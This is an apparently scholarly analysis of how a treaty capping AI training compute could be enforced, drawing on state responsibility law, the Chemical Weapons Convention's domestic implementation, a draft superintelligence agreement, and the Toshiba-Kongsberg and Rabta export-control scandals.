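Suppose A's ministry licenses a laboratory to run the 20,000 chips for 130 days. At about 6.9 × 10²³ operations a day, the run would total 9 × 10²⁵, under the cap of 10²⁶. On day 130 the laboratory reports that it has finished, but it secretly continues to day 180. The run passes the cap on about day 145 and ends at 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the treaty relied on attribution alone, A would probably not be responsible, because the laboratory acted for its own benefit and against the terms of its licence. That would change if a defence official, acting in that capacity, had asked it to continue, even without his superiors' permission, because a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity. If A's army later bought the model, that would look suspicious, but using the model probably doesn't amount to adopting the conduct that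 produced it.

Under a due diligence rule, A's responsibility depends mostly on what its officials knew and did in the 15 days between the false report and the cap. If the ministry receives electricity readings on day 140 that show no drop in the building's consumption, and officials file them and do nothing, A has a poor defence. If instead the laboratory has tampered with the meter, and the ministry has trained inspectors who make unannounced visits, A may have done all that the treaty required. But this defence lasts only until officials discover the run, when they have to act. A warning from B with the building's address would make inaction much harder to defend.

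Under a rule modelled on Article VI, A is responsible from day 145 even if the laboratory fooled a competent inspectorate. B has to prove only that the run exceeded the cap and belonged to A. The International Law Commission recognises a defence of *force majeure* when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible. That defence would probably not apply here, because cheating by a licensed company is a foreseeable risk, which A accepted when it agreed to answer for the company's conduct.

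### Which rule an AI agreement should use

Something like Article VI is preferable mainly because it gives governments a stronger incentive to supervise their laboratories. A government that has met a due diligence standard gains no further legal protection by spending more on inspectors, whereas a government that answers for every overrun benefits each time it prevents one. The rule also suits B's limited access to evidence, since B might estimate the size of a run from satellite images and chip records but would need A's inspection files to prove negligence.

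The first objection to making states answer for their companies is that some might refuse to sign. Nauru, a small Pacific state that wanted to sponsor a mining company, prompted the seabed opinion by warning that some developing countries could not bear the legal risks of sponsorship. A government unsure of its hold over its AI companies might refuse a strict rule for the same reason, or accept it only with a cap too high for anyone to reach. Some reluctance would be informative, since a state that will not answer for its companies may know of weaknesses in its inspectorate that B does not.

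Self-reporting is a more serious problem. Suppose A's ministry discovers the overrun before B does, B has a 30% chance of finding out on its own, and A would lose 100 units from the agreed penalty. A would then lose 30 units on average by staying silent and 100 by reporting, so it has a reason to stay silent unless the penalty after a prompt report is below 30. If the treaty added a 50-unit penalty for concealment, the average loss from silence would rise to 45, and the reduced penalty would only have to be below that. A due diligence rule avoids this problem for a careful government, which can report without admitting a breach, but not for a careless one.

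Other treaties offer a partial model. ITLOS ruled out strict liability (liability without fault) for states that sponsor seabed mining, but it noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with limits on the amount payable. It also recognised that if a sponsoring state has been diligent and its contractor cannot pay for all the damage, nobody may be liable for the remainder. It could only suggest a trust fund to cover that gap.

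An AI agreement could make the state responsible for every training run above the cap, with a modest fixed penalty and a large reduction for prompt reporting. It could separately require the state to license, meter and inspect its laboratories, and reserve the heaviest penalties for governments that ordered a run, ignored a warning or hid what they knew. Combining the two rules seems better than using either alone. Strict responsibility gives other parties a remedy without a long argument about fault, but it reveals little about whether the state was unable or unwilling to stop the laboratory. Licensing, metering and inspection records would provide some evidence of which it was.

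### What a legal finding is worth to a rival

A finding against A would be most useful while the run was still under way, because a state has to cease a continuing breach and may also have to guarantee that it will not repeat it. If the treaty protects an interest that all its parties share, any party can demand both, although only an injured state can claim reparation for itself. But the run lasts 180 days, while *Pulp Mills* took about four years and *Bosnia v. Serbia* nearly fourteen, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The treaty would therefore have to name a tribunal and give it power to issue urgent orders.

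After the run, B would want A to restore the earlier situation, which lawyers call restitution. The obvious way to do this is to delete the model's parameters, but B could not easily confirm that every copy was gone, and the laboratory's engineers would remember what they had learned.

Money is a poor substitute for a lost lead. Compensation covers financially assessable damage, and the International Court of Justice requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. B would have to show how far ahead it would have been without the run, how much that lead was worth, and how much of the loss came from A's breach rather than ordinary competition. The *Alabama* arbitrators refused to compensate the United States for the prolongation of the war or for the shipping business it had lost to Britain. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court awarded no compensation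 for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that proper efforts would have averted it.

Even a clear award may achieve little against a state that refuses to pay. Albania did not settle the *Corfu Channel* award until the 1990s. The United States rejected the *Nicaragua* judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China has the same veto power.

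B could exercise its right to respond without anyone's permission. The general law allows an injured state to take proportionate countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, to press the other state to comply. A material breach can also entitle it to suspend the treaty. But under a due diligence rule, B would have neither right if A had supervised the laboratory properly, and would still have to respect the cap while a company in A owned a model that exceeded it. Under strict responsibility B could respond, but if it responded with its own large training run, both countries would have models that the treaty was meant to prevent.

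The parties could avoid this by agreeing on the response beforehand. Some fisheries bodies deduct a country's overcatch from its later quota. After an overrun, an AI treaty could similarly lower A's cap for a fixed period, or require A to keep the laboratory's chips idle under B's inspection. Neither measure would require a tribunal to put a price on B's lost lead, but both would still depend on A's ability to make the laboratory obey.

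## Turning a treaty into domestic law: the Chemical Weapons Convention

A laboratory in country A has to obey A's statutes, but in most legal systems a treaty between A and B does not bind it directly. To fine the laboratory or send inspectors into its data centre, A usually needs implementing legislation, meaning domestic law that makes a treaty's rules binding on people and companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best example of how such laws work, because it covers thousands of commercial factories that make products such as dyes, plastics and medicines. The convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. The United States ratified it on 25 April 1997, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the same date for China. By ratifying it, both governments agreed to let international inspectors into their companies' plants.

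### From Article VII to the factory gate

The Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires each member to pass penal legislation extending the ban to everyone on its territory and to its own citizens abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, has circulated a model clause that begins "No person shall" and repeats the treaty's list of forbidden acts almost word for word. The OPCW accepts either criminal or administrative penalties.

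Each member must also set up a national authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other members. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), this office is the only official institution entitled to share a member's information with the OPCW's staff. The OPCW's official information about a country's factories therefore depends on what their operators have told their own government.

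The ban itself depends on what a chemical is intended for. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that appears on none of the treaty's lists. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, as he recounts in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

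Inspectors cannot measure what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and commercial use. The annex to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the yearly quantities at which a plant must report and at which inspectors may visit.

| Category | Examples | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, ricin | 100 grams, for medical or research work | All declared facilities |
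| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes for most | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. An ink company that uses 12 tonnes of it in a year tells its national authority, which includes the plant in the country's annual declaration. Because 12 tonnes is above the inspection threshold, OPCW inspectors may visit on 48 hours' notice. According to guidance from India's National Authority CWC, the company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours on the site, its safety rules and its confidential areas, and they can then enter the plant, question staff and read the records. They check whether the declaration was accurate and whether the plant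 is making any Schedule 1 chemicals.

The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, 10 at Schedule 3 plants and 130 at other chemical plants. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 the Director-General warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain's ambassador, Rampling, supported a return to 241 a year. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so a typical plant is likely to be inspected less than once a decade.

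A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The treaty text published by the U.S. government gives the accused state 36 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to bring them to the edge of the site. The accused state can then cover sensitive equipment or shut down computers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it cannot turn the inspectors away. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, possibly because governments are reluctant to reveal their intelligence or fear that inspectors will find nothing.

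### What the United States held back

The United States was slow to apply the treaty to its own companies. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, 18 months after ratification, and the Commerce Department issued its rules for companies at the end of December 1999. The OPCW first inspected American industry in May 2000, almost three years after it began inspecting plants in other countries. Until then, the United States was bound by the treaty, but other members had no way to check American factories.

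The act makes it a crime for any person to make, possess or use a chemical weapon, and it requires companies to keep records and file reports. It also limits inspections in ways that other members had to take into account.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so the government must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge. They can get one by showing that the OPCW chose the plant under its normal selection rules, without any evidence of a crime, so a company can delay the inspectors but probably can't keep them out. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which could be a much bigger obstacle. The accusing state might have to let an American judge see intelligence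 that it would rather keep secret, and the hearing would use up some of the 36 hours.

The act also allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty gives members no such right, and domestic law does not excuse a breach. If the president used this power, the other members could object that the treaty had been breached, but they would not get their inspection, probably at one of the sites that concerned them most.

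Another provision forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. The treaty lets the OPCW have samples analysed at approved laboratories abroad when testing on site is not enough. Inspectors in the United States have to rely instead on their own portable equipment or on laboratories in the country under suspicion.

The president's power to refuse an inspection and the rule on samples matter mostly to a rival that suspects the US government itself. If a company has deceived both Washington and the OPCW, the president has little reason to protect it, nor does an American laboratory have much reason to distort its findings. The warrant rules are the greater worry in that case, because the company can insist on a warrant even when the government wants to cooperate.

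A criminal case tested the act's reach. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

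In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Bond's conviction. Six justices reasoned that Congress had not clearly said it meant to reach purely local crimes, which the states normally prosecute. The other three thought that Congress had no constitutional power to punish what Bond did, even to implement a treaty. The ruling did little harm to other members of the Convention, since Pennsylvania could have prosecuted her for assault and the Court did not question the act's use against terrorists. But it means that a statute that copies a treaty's broad wording may bind private people less than it appears to. An AI cap has a stronger legal basis, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and a 20,000-chip training run is plainly commercial. The drafters should still state expressly that the cap covers a run inside a single state by a company with no foreign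 connections.

### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators for years and then lobbied the Senate to ratify the Convention. Its members did not sell chemical weapons and did not want the public to associate them with those who did. They also risked losing exports if the United States stayed out, because the Convention bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it and restricts trade in Schedule 3 chemicals with them. The association warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports.

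The companies worried most about industrial espionage, and the negotiators took this seriously. The annex on confidential information is as binding as the treaty's main articles, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Britain's energy department, DESNZ, which runs the country's national authority, says the treaty entered into force there after intensive consultations with the chemical industry.

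AI companies share some of these motives. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. The company argued that such promises do not work unless competitors make equivalent ones. A company that believes this should welcome a law that binds its rivals equally. But Sofi notes that frontier developers also have a strong incentive to avoid any framework that constrains them more than their competitors.

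Trade restrictions could create a further incentive. If countries outside an AI agreement could not buy advanced chips, developers would have a strong reason to want their government to be part of it.

The main difference is that AI companies would have to give up more. The chemical treaty banned a product chemical companies weren't selling and required some paperwork for the rest, whereas a strict cap on training would ban the next model a developer planned to sell. AI companies might therefore support common reporting rules and strong protection for secrets, as the chemical companies did, but oppose a cap low enough to affect them. Some of their staff and executives do fear catastrophe from advanced AI, which could soften that opposition, but A's government shouldn't count on it.

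### An AI statute on the same pattern

The United States has no comparable law for AI, although bills to regulate frontier developers are pending in Congress. Suppose country A uses the chemical laws as a model for enforcing its cap of 10²⁶ operations.

The statute should cover training runs. It could prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations that someone else used to train the starting model. That wording would also cover companies that build on open-weight models. The chemical treaty also bans helping others to break it, and A could likewise make it an offence to rent out chips for a run that the provider knows is illegal. The ban should apply to A's own ministries, because otherwise a secret military run would be legal under A's domestic law.

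Declarations should start well below the cap, just as an ink company reports its thiodiglycol long before it holds enough to be a concern. Cloud providers might, for example, have to declare every customer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations in a year. If the company in the earlier example split its run between two providers, both would have to report the company, and the national authority could add the two figures, provided the company gave both providers its real name. Chip owners would also have to register. About 800 of the chips in the example would need a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a registration threshold of 500 chips would leave some margin for faster ones.

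A could make access for inspectors a condition of registration, so that nobody could lawfully operate a large cluster while keeping them out. Inspectors would need to read job logs and electricity meters and question engineers, and a judge should be on call to issue warrants. The authority also needs the power to stop work quickly, which matters less in a chemical plant. An order to suspend a run should take effect within hours, and the company could challenge it in court afterwards.

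The penalties in the American chemical law would be far too small for a large AI training run. Congress set the civil fine for refusing an inspection at up to $25,000 per violation, though a knowing refusal can also bring a year in prison. The 20,000-chip run uses 72 million chip-hours over 150 days, which would cost $144 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Even if each day counted as a separate refusal, the fines would total $3.75 million, less than 3% of that cost. A should tie its fines to the cost of the run, allow officials to seize the chips, and make executives personally liable for false declarations.

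Secrets are harder to protect in AI inspections than in chemical ones, because someone who copies a model's parameters has the product itself, while a visitor who learns a reaction temperature still needs a factory to use it. Inspectors should therefore work on the company's premises, under supervision and with a log of everything they open. The American chemical law exempts companies' confidential information from public disclosure and lets them sue the government for certain losses that inspections cause. AI developers would probably insist on at least these protections.

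### The domestic duties in the 2025 draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted an agreement that would require much more of governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would oblige each party to "prohibit and prevent" work towards superhuman AI within its jurisdiction. Parties could not let anyone train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that limit in about a day and a half.

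For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the government would have to hand over the training code and an estimate of the compute before the run began, and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Each government could therefore veto these runs by the other's companies, whereas OPCW inspectors cannot stop a lawful factory from operating. A government that discovered a run over the limit would have to report and halt it.

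The draft also requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat using only unmonitored chips would have to wait at least that long or link many small clusters. An annotated version from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives each government 120 days to find all clusters above the threshold and move them into declared facilities. The United States needed three years to open its chemical plants to inspectors, even though the owners supported the treaty and the plants' locations were known. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic unless governments have built their chip registers beforehand.

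The articles on the agreement's purpose and on training leave each government to decide how to implement them in its own law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention more specifically requires penal legislation and a national authority. A rival can check early whether both exist. An AI agreement could usefully add the same requirement, with a deadline before the first limits take effect.

The two versions of the draft also treat company secrets differently. Scher and colleagues would share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments to help each verify the other's compliance. The version from If Anyone Builds It would keep that information inside an international agency unless the agency found a violation. Developers would surely prefer this, but Washington and Beijing might not trust the agency to notice every violation. Both versions forbid unauthorised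 copying of the data, and Scher and colleagues add that inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. Like the American rule on chemical samples, these restrictions protect the owner but make it harder to get an independent second opinion.

### Moving thresholds, copied models and paper laws

Chemistry changes more slowly than AI, but updates to the chemical treaty have still lagged behind it. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals. Members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the change applied in national law in 82 member states, 12 more were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not reported doing so to the OPCW.

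A delay like that would make a cap on training compute ineffective. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after five years a company needs only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to do what once took 10²⁶. For chemicals, some countries avoid this delay by referring in their laws to the treaty's current list instead of copying it, and A could do the same with the cap. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

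American courts may resist rules that change automatically. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, were not law that it could enforce. Congress would probably have to authorise an American agency to adopt each new threshold through a fast procedure, and other parties would then depend on that agency to act.

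The chemical treaty bans weapons of any composition, which is useful when its lists go out of date. Such a ban is difficult to copy for AI because training a powerful model, unlike poisoning someone, is consistent with many purposes. Scher and colleagues deal with this by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption may be acceptable in a treaty between states, but it would be much harder to defend in the criminal trial of an engineer. A's statute should therefore make exceeding the cap an offence whatever the motive.

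AI models are also intangible. In November 2025, almost a year after the Assad government fell, inspectors at a Syrian site took samples that showed signs of nerve agents. A trained model leaves no such residue, and its owner can copy it abroad and delete the original before inspectors arrive. This is a strong objection to a law that tries to control finished models, but a weaker one to a law that controls training, which needs chips and electricity. Chemical inspectors compare what a plant bought with what it made and sold. AI inspectors could similarly compare the chip-hours a data centre had available with the chip-hours recorded in its customers' accounts. If 72 million were missing, the operator would have to explain the gap. The comparison would not reveal a better training method, though, and researchers can memorise one and take it with them when they leave.

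A government can also pass a good law and not apply it. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members had reported implementing legislation to the OPCW, up from 142 in 2013, but only 130 had laws that covered all the basic requirements. Every member except Somalia had a national authority. Only 118 reported full legal powers for inspectors to enter plants, although many of the others have no plants to declare. Governments report these figures themselves, and some told the OPCW that they had no complete overview of their own laws on the subject. Only nine of the 27 with no reported legislation answered its latest request for information. The totals do not show how often an authority has audited a company or prosecuted anyone, which would be better evidence of how well it oversees industry.

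Joining the Convention does not guarantee compliance, as Syria shows. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which inspectors saw destroyed. Documents and interviews gathered since the Assad government fell in December 2024 have confirmed that Syria deliberately left many important parts of its programme out of the declaration. No law on private companies would have prevented this voluntary defection, because the state was hiding its own weapons.

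The new government says it wants to comply but lacks the money and expertise. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW had asked the Syrian national authority to keep the cylinders where they were. When the inspectors arrived, the authority's officials said the cylinders were gone and they did not know where. The next day they reported that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had apparently destroyed them. The authority opened an investigation, but it had evidently been unable to protect evidence on its own country's military base. An AI authority that cannot give orders to the defence ministry, or to a politically connected developer, could similarly have to tell B that evidence has disappeared.

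## When allied governments failed to police exporters: Toshiba, Kongsberg and Rabta

Unlike the Syrian officials who lost track of the gas cylinders, the governments of Japan, Norway and West Germany in the 1980s had plenty of money and expertise. They were also allies of the United States and shared its aim of keeping weapons technology from hostile states. Even so, companies in all three countries supplied such technology for years before officials stopped them.

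### Shared lists, separate licences

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. Through it, the United States and its allies agreed on which goods to keep from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement. No treaty bound its members, its decisions had to be unanimous, and it could not punish a government that ignored them. It kept secret lists of nuclear goods, munitions and industrial goods with military uses. A government that wanted to allow the sale of a listed item was supposed to ask the others for an exception, but each government judged for itself whether a sale needed one.

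National governments did all the enforcement. An exporter applied to its own country's trade ministry for a licence, and that country's customs officers and police were responsible for catching violators. CoCom had about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, according to Wrubel, while a single office of the US Commerce Department had 488.

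*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a study of the affair from the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, adds that customs services in Norway, Japan and the United States were not equipped to examine exported goods. In practice they checked papers the exporter had written. An AI agreement would work in much the same way if governments agreed on a cap and each then licensed its own laboratories based on what the laboratories declared.

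### Propeller machines for Leningrad

In the autumn of 1979 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of computer-guided milling machines, which cut metal into precise shapes. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could shape ship propellers up to 11 metres across. To cut complicated curves, the machines could control movement along nine axes at once, whereas CoCom's normal limit was two axes.

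The Soviet buyers wanted the controllers, the computers that guide the machines, to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. They also made clear that the equipment had to exceed CoCom's limits. Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981.

Both companies lied to their governments. Toshiba Machine applied to export a two-axis model and said it was for an electric power utility in Leningrad. Wrubel notes that the model on the application was not in the company's sales brochures, but no Japanese inspector queried it. Kongsberg declared that its controller was the permitted version. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and early 1984, and employees of both companies travelled there to set them up. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines, according to King's College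 London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

Kongsberg's computer division was losing money and close to collapse, and Wicken sees the illegal contracts as an attempt to save it. He also found that many Norwegian engineers had little respect for CoCom, which they regarded as a way to protect American industry from competition. State ownership did little to prevent the contracts. The industry ministry owned Kongsberg but rarely intervened, and defence officials had complained in the early 1960s that the state's arms factories tended to tell them what to do.

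Toshiba Corporation commissioned an inquiry by an American law firm, which found that top management at Toshiba Machine had made the decision, the Christian Science Monitor reported. The inquiry also described stifled whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*.

### A letter to CoCom

Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, Hitori Kumagai, knew about the sale. After the firm dismissed him, he reportedly demanded money from Toshiba for his silence and did not get it. He wrote to CoCom in December 1985. King's College London also records a second account, compatible with the first, in which the US Defense Department worked out what had happened after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

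CoCom told Japan about the letter that month, but Japan did not open a full investigation for more than a year. In December 1986 two Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo with the details and, in their view, got evasive answers. According to Wicken, the investigation began only after the US defense secretary contacted his Japanese counterpart directly.

Norway learned of Kongsberg's involvement in late January 1987. Its trade ministry reviewed the company's licence applications and found no sign of a breach, but the applications were false. The police began investigating in March, searched the company's files and soon confirmed the American account. Johan Jørgen Holst, the defence minister, later explained the initial scepticism by saying that earlier American allegations had not held up. Officials also found it hard to believe that a large, respected company would deliberately break the rules.

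The police then examined Kongsberg's other sales. More than 100 of the 141 controllers it had sold to the Soviet Union turned out to be illegal exports. Most were three-axis models that the ministry might well have licensed if the company had asked, but Wicken counts 17 that gave the Soviet Union technology beyond what CoCom would have accepted.

### Penalties and reforms

Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime under Norwegian law, so prosecutors charged Kongsberg's British sales manager with giving the ministry false information. The government closed Kongsberg's trading company and ordered a review of its export licences going back to 1970. It also proposed a law that would increase penalties and extend the limitation period from two years to ten. It planned to check companies at random and increase licensing staff by about 50%.

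A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The trade ministry barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London cites an estimate that the ban cost the company more than $100 million, about six times the value of the nine-axis contract. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned, although Wrubel found no evidence that they had known of the sale. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and planned to increase its number of inspectors from 34 to 80.

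Many members of Congress wanted to punish the companies themselves, and some smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected, arguing in a paper now in the CIA archive that helping Japan and Norway strengthen their controls would work better than mandatory sanctions. American companies that relied on Toshiba's components also lobbied against the ban. Congress eventually put a milder version into the 1988 trade act, which among other things stopped the US government from buying Toshiba computers and certain other products until the end of 1991.

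The threat of sanctions probably influenced Norway and Japan more than the sanctions that followed. While Congress was debating sanctions in June 1987, Norway's prime minister wrote to Reagan and promised a law criminalizing breaches of CoCom's rules. Japan's trade minister made an emergency trip to Washington the next month.

### How much quieter did the submarines become?

Some American politicians said that the machines had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth of its previous level, and that new detection equipment would cost up to $30 billion. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be of much use.

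There are good reasons to doubt the larger claims. A submarine's engines, its pumps and the water flowing past its hull also make noise, so a better propeller solves only part of the problem. Wicken cites Norwegian defence researchers who believed that many small improvements had been halving the noise every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate it would fall to a twentieth in about 13 years without any single breakthrough. The Soviet Union had also learned from John Walker, its spy in the US Navy, how well the Americans could hear Soviet submarines. The Los Angeles Times noted that US officials contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

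Toshiba argued that the Soviet Union already had similar French machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Wicken's research gives the claim some support. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied controllers for French five-axis machines that went to Soviet shipyards, including the Baltic yard. CoCom's members disagreed at the time about whether their rules covered such equipment.

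The Norwegian assessment is the most plausible. Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, but slowly, and the new machines let the shipyard make many more of them for a fleet of about 300 submarines. So the sale probably mattered, though much less than the angriest senators believed. Wicken argues that a Pentagon office publicised the case partly to defend strict American export controls, which Congress was then thinking of relaxing. If country B discovers a hidden training run, it will also struggle to separate what the run contributed from progress that A's developers would have made anyway, and B's officials may have their own reasons to exaggerate the run's importance.

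### A medicine factory at Rabta

The Libyan plant at Rabta, about 40 miles from Tripoli, was one of the largest chemical weapons factories in the developing world, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. Libya said that it made medicines. Companies from a dozen countries helped to build it, and Imhausen-Chemie, a firm in the West German town of Lahr, played a central part. The firm's cover story was a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. In his speech *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, the Republican senator Jesse Helms (1989) said that Salzgitter, a company owned by the West German state, had assigned 45 engineers to design the plant.

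The West German federal government later gave parliament a detailed account of what its officials had known, including secret intelligence reports (Bundesregierung 1989). In April 1980 the foreign intelligence service, the BND, reported that Libya was planning to make chemical weapons with the help of East and West German experts, but added that the plant might be an ordinary chemical factory. Some of its later reports were wrong. In 1983, for example, it placed a mustard gas plant at Abu Kammash, and in 1988 it concluded that there was none. Helms counts 24 "positive" BND reports before 1989, but his summary leaves out some of these doubts and makes the warnings look clearer than they were.

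In July 1985 the embassy in Moscow passed on a much more specific warning, a tip that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical plant and that a state-owned German company was involved. The customer was keeping the site secret and had asked for glass pipes instead of steel ones, which made some of the specialists suspect that the plant would produce poison gas. The source mentioned Libya as the real destination.

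The economics ministry asked the export licensing office to check, and the office found that Imhausen had not applied for any licences. The BND replied that it had no information of its own, that many German firms could build such a plant and that glass pipes did not point to poison gas. Imhausen's name does not appear again in Helms's chronology until May 1988, when the US embassy gave it to Bonn.

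The lack of a licence application was weak evidence that a company had not exported illegally, because smugglers have no reason to apply. Much of the work also needed no licence. Companies could freely export the know-how for a chemical plant, and German engineers who helped to build a poison gas factory abroad were not committing a crime. According to the Bundesregierung's *Zum Problem einer Proliferation von chemischen Massenvernichtungsmitteln durch Firmen aus der Bundesrepublik* (1990), the licensing office had certified that the type of electronic control system suspected of reaching Libya could be exported to any country without a licence. The system had many civilian uses, and the manufacturer did not have to name a destination.

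### Bonn's denials and reversal

By August 1987 the BND had satellite pictures that suggested a weapons factory at Rabta. In January 1988 the embassy in Tripoli reported that German companies were involved, but another report the next day said they probably weren't. The government maintains that it first had enough evidence for an investigation in July 1988, when an allied intelligence service supplied more details about Imhausen. Customs investigators began work on 2 August. The US secretary of state and the director of the CIA briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl in November.

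The New York Times put the story on its front page on 1 January 1989. The West German government at first said it had no proof, and an initial inquiry cleared Imhausen. Within about a week, however, government sources confirmed that German firms had helped Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Germans Confirm They Helped Libya*. Customs officers raided three companies on 25 January and found evidence of illegal exports. The government published its report on 15 February. JTA's *W. Germany Confesses, Now Says It Knew of Gas Plant in 1980* pointed out that the government had previously claimed to have learned of German involvement only in 1988.

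Helms accuses West German officials of ignoring warnings because their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. He cites the American note of May 1988, which the foreign minister allegedly did not see for eight months, and the lack of any punishment for the delay. The government insists that it never tolerated the exports and that the law left it few powers. The legal gaps were real, but Bonn could have closed them earlier. It had widened its controls on chemical equipment in 1984, after reports that German companies were helping Iraq to make poison gas, but had left know-how uncontrolled. Its lack of legal power was therefore partly its own choice, even if no official wanted Libya to have the plant.

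Police arrested Imhausen's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, in May 1989, and a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years in prison in June 1990. By March of that year, prosecutors were investigating 19 people. The government had extended controls to 50 chemical ingredients and to transfers of technology, hired more staff and proposed new criminal penalties to parliament. But its lawyers found no basis in international law for demanding the exported equipment back, because Libya had not broken any obligation to West Germany.

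### What the two cases have in common

| | Toshiba and Kongsberg | Imhausen and Rabta |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Export revenue, and the survival of Kongsberg's computer division | Export revenue |
| Warning signs | A model missing from the brochures; staff working at a Soviet shipyard | A secret site, unusual pipes and years of intelligence reports |
| Time to detection | Over four and a half years from Kongsberg's contract to Kumagai's letter | Three years from the Moscow tip to the customs investigation |
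| Who exposed it | A dismissed trader and the Pentagon | An embassy's source, US intelligence and the press |
| What helped restore trust | Resignations, trade bans, prosecutions and stricter controls | Disclosure of secret reports, prosecutions and stricter controls |

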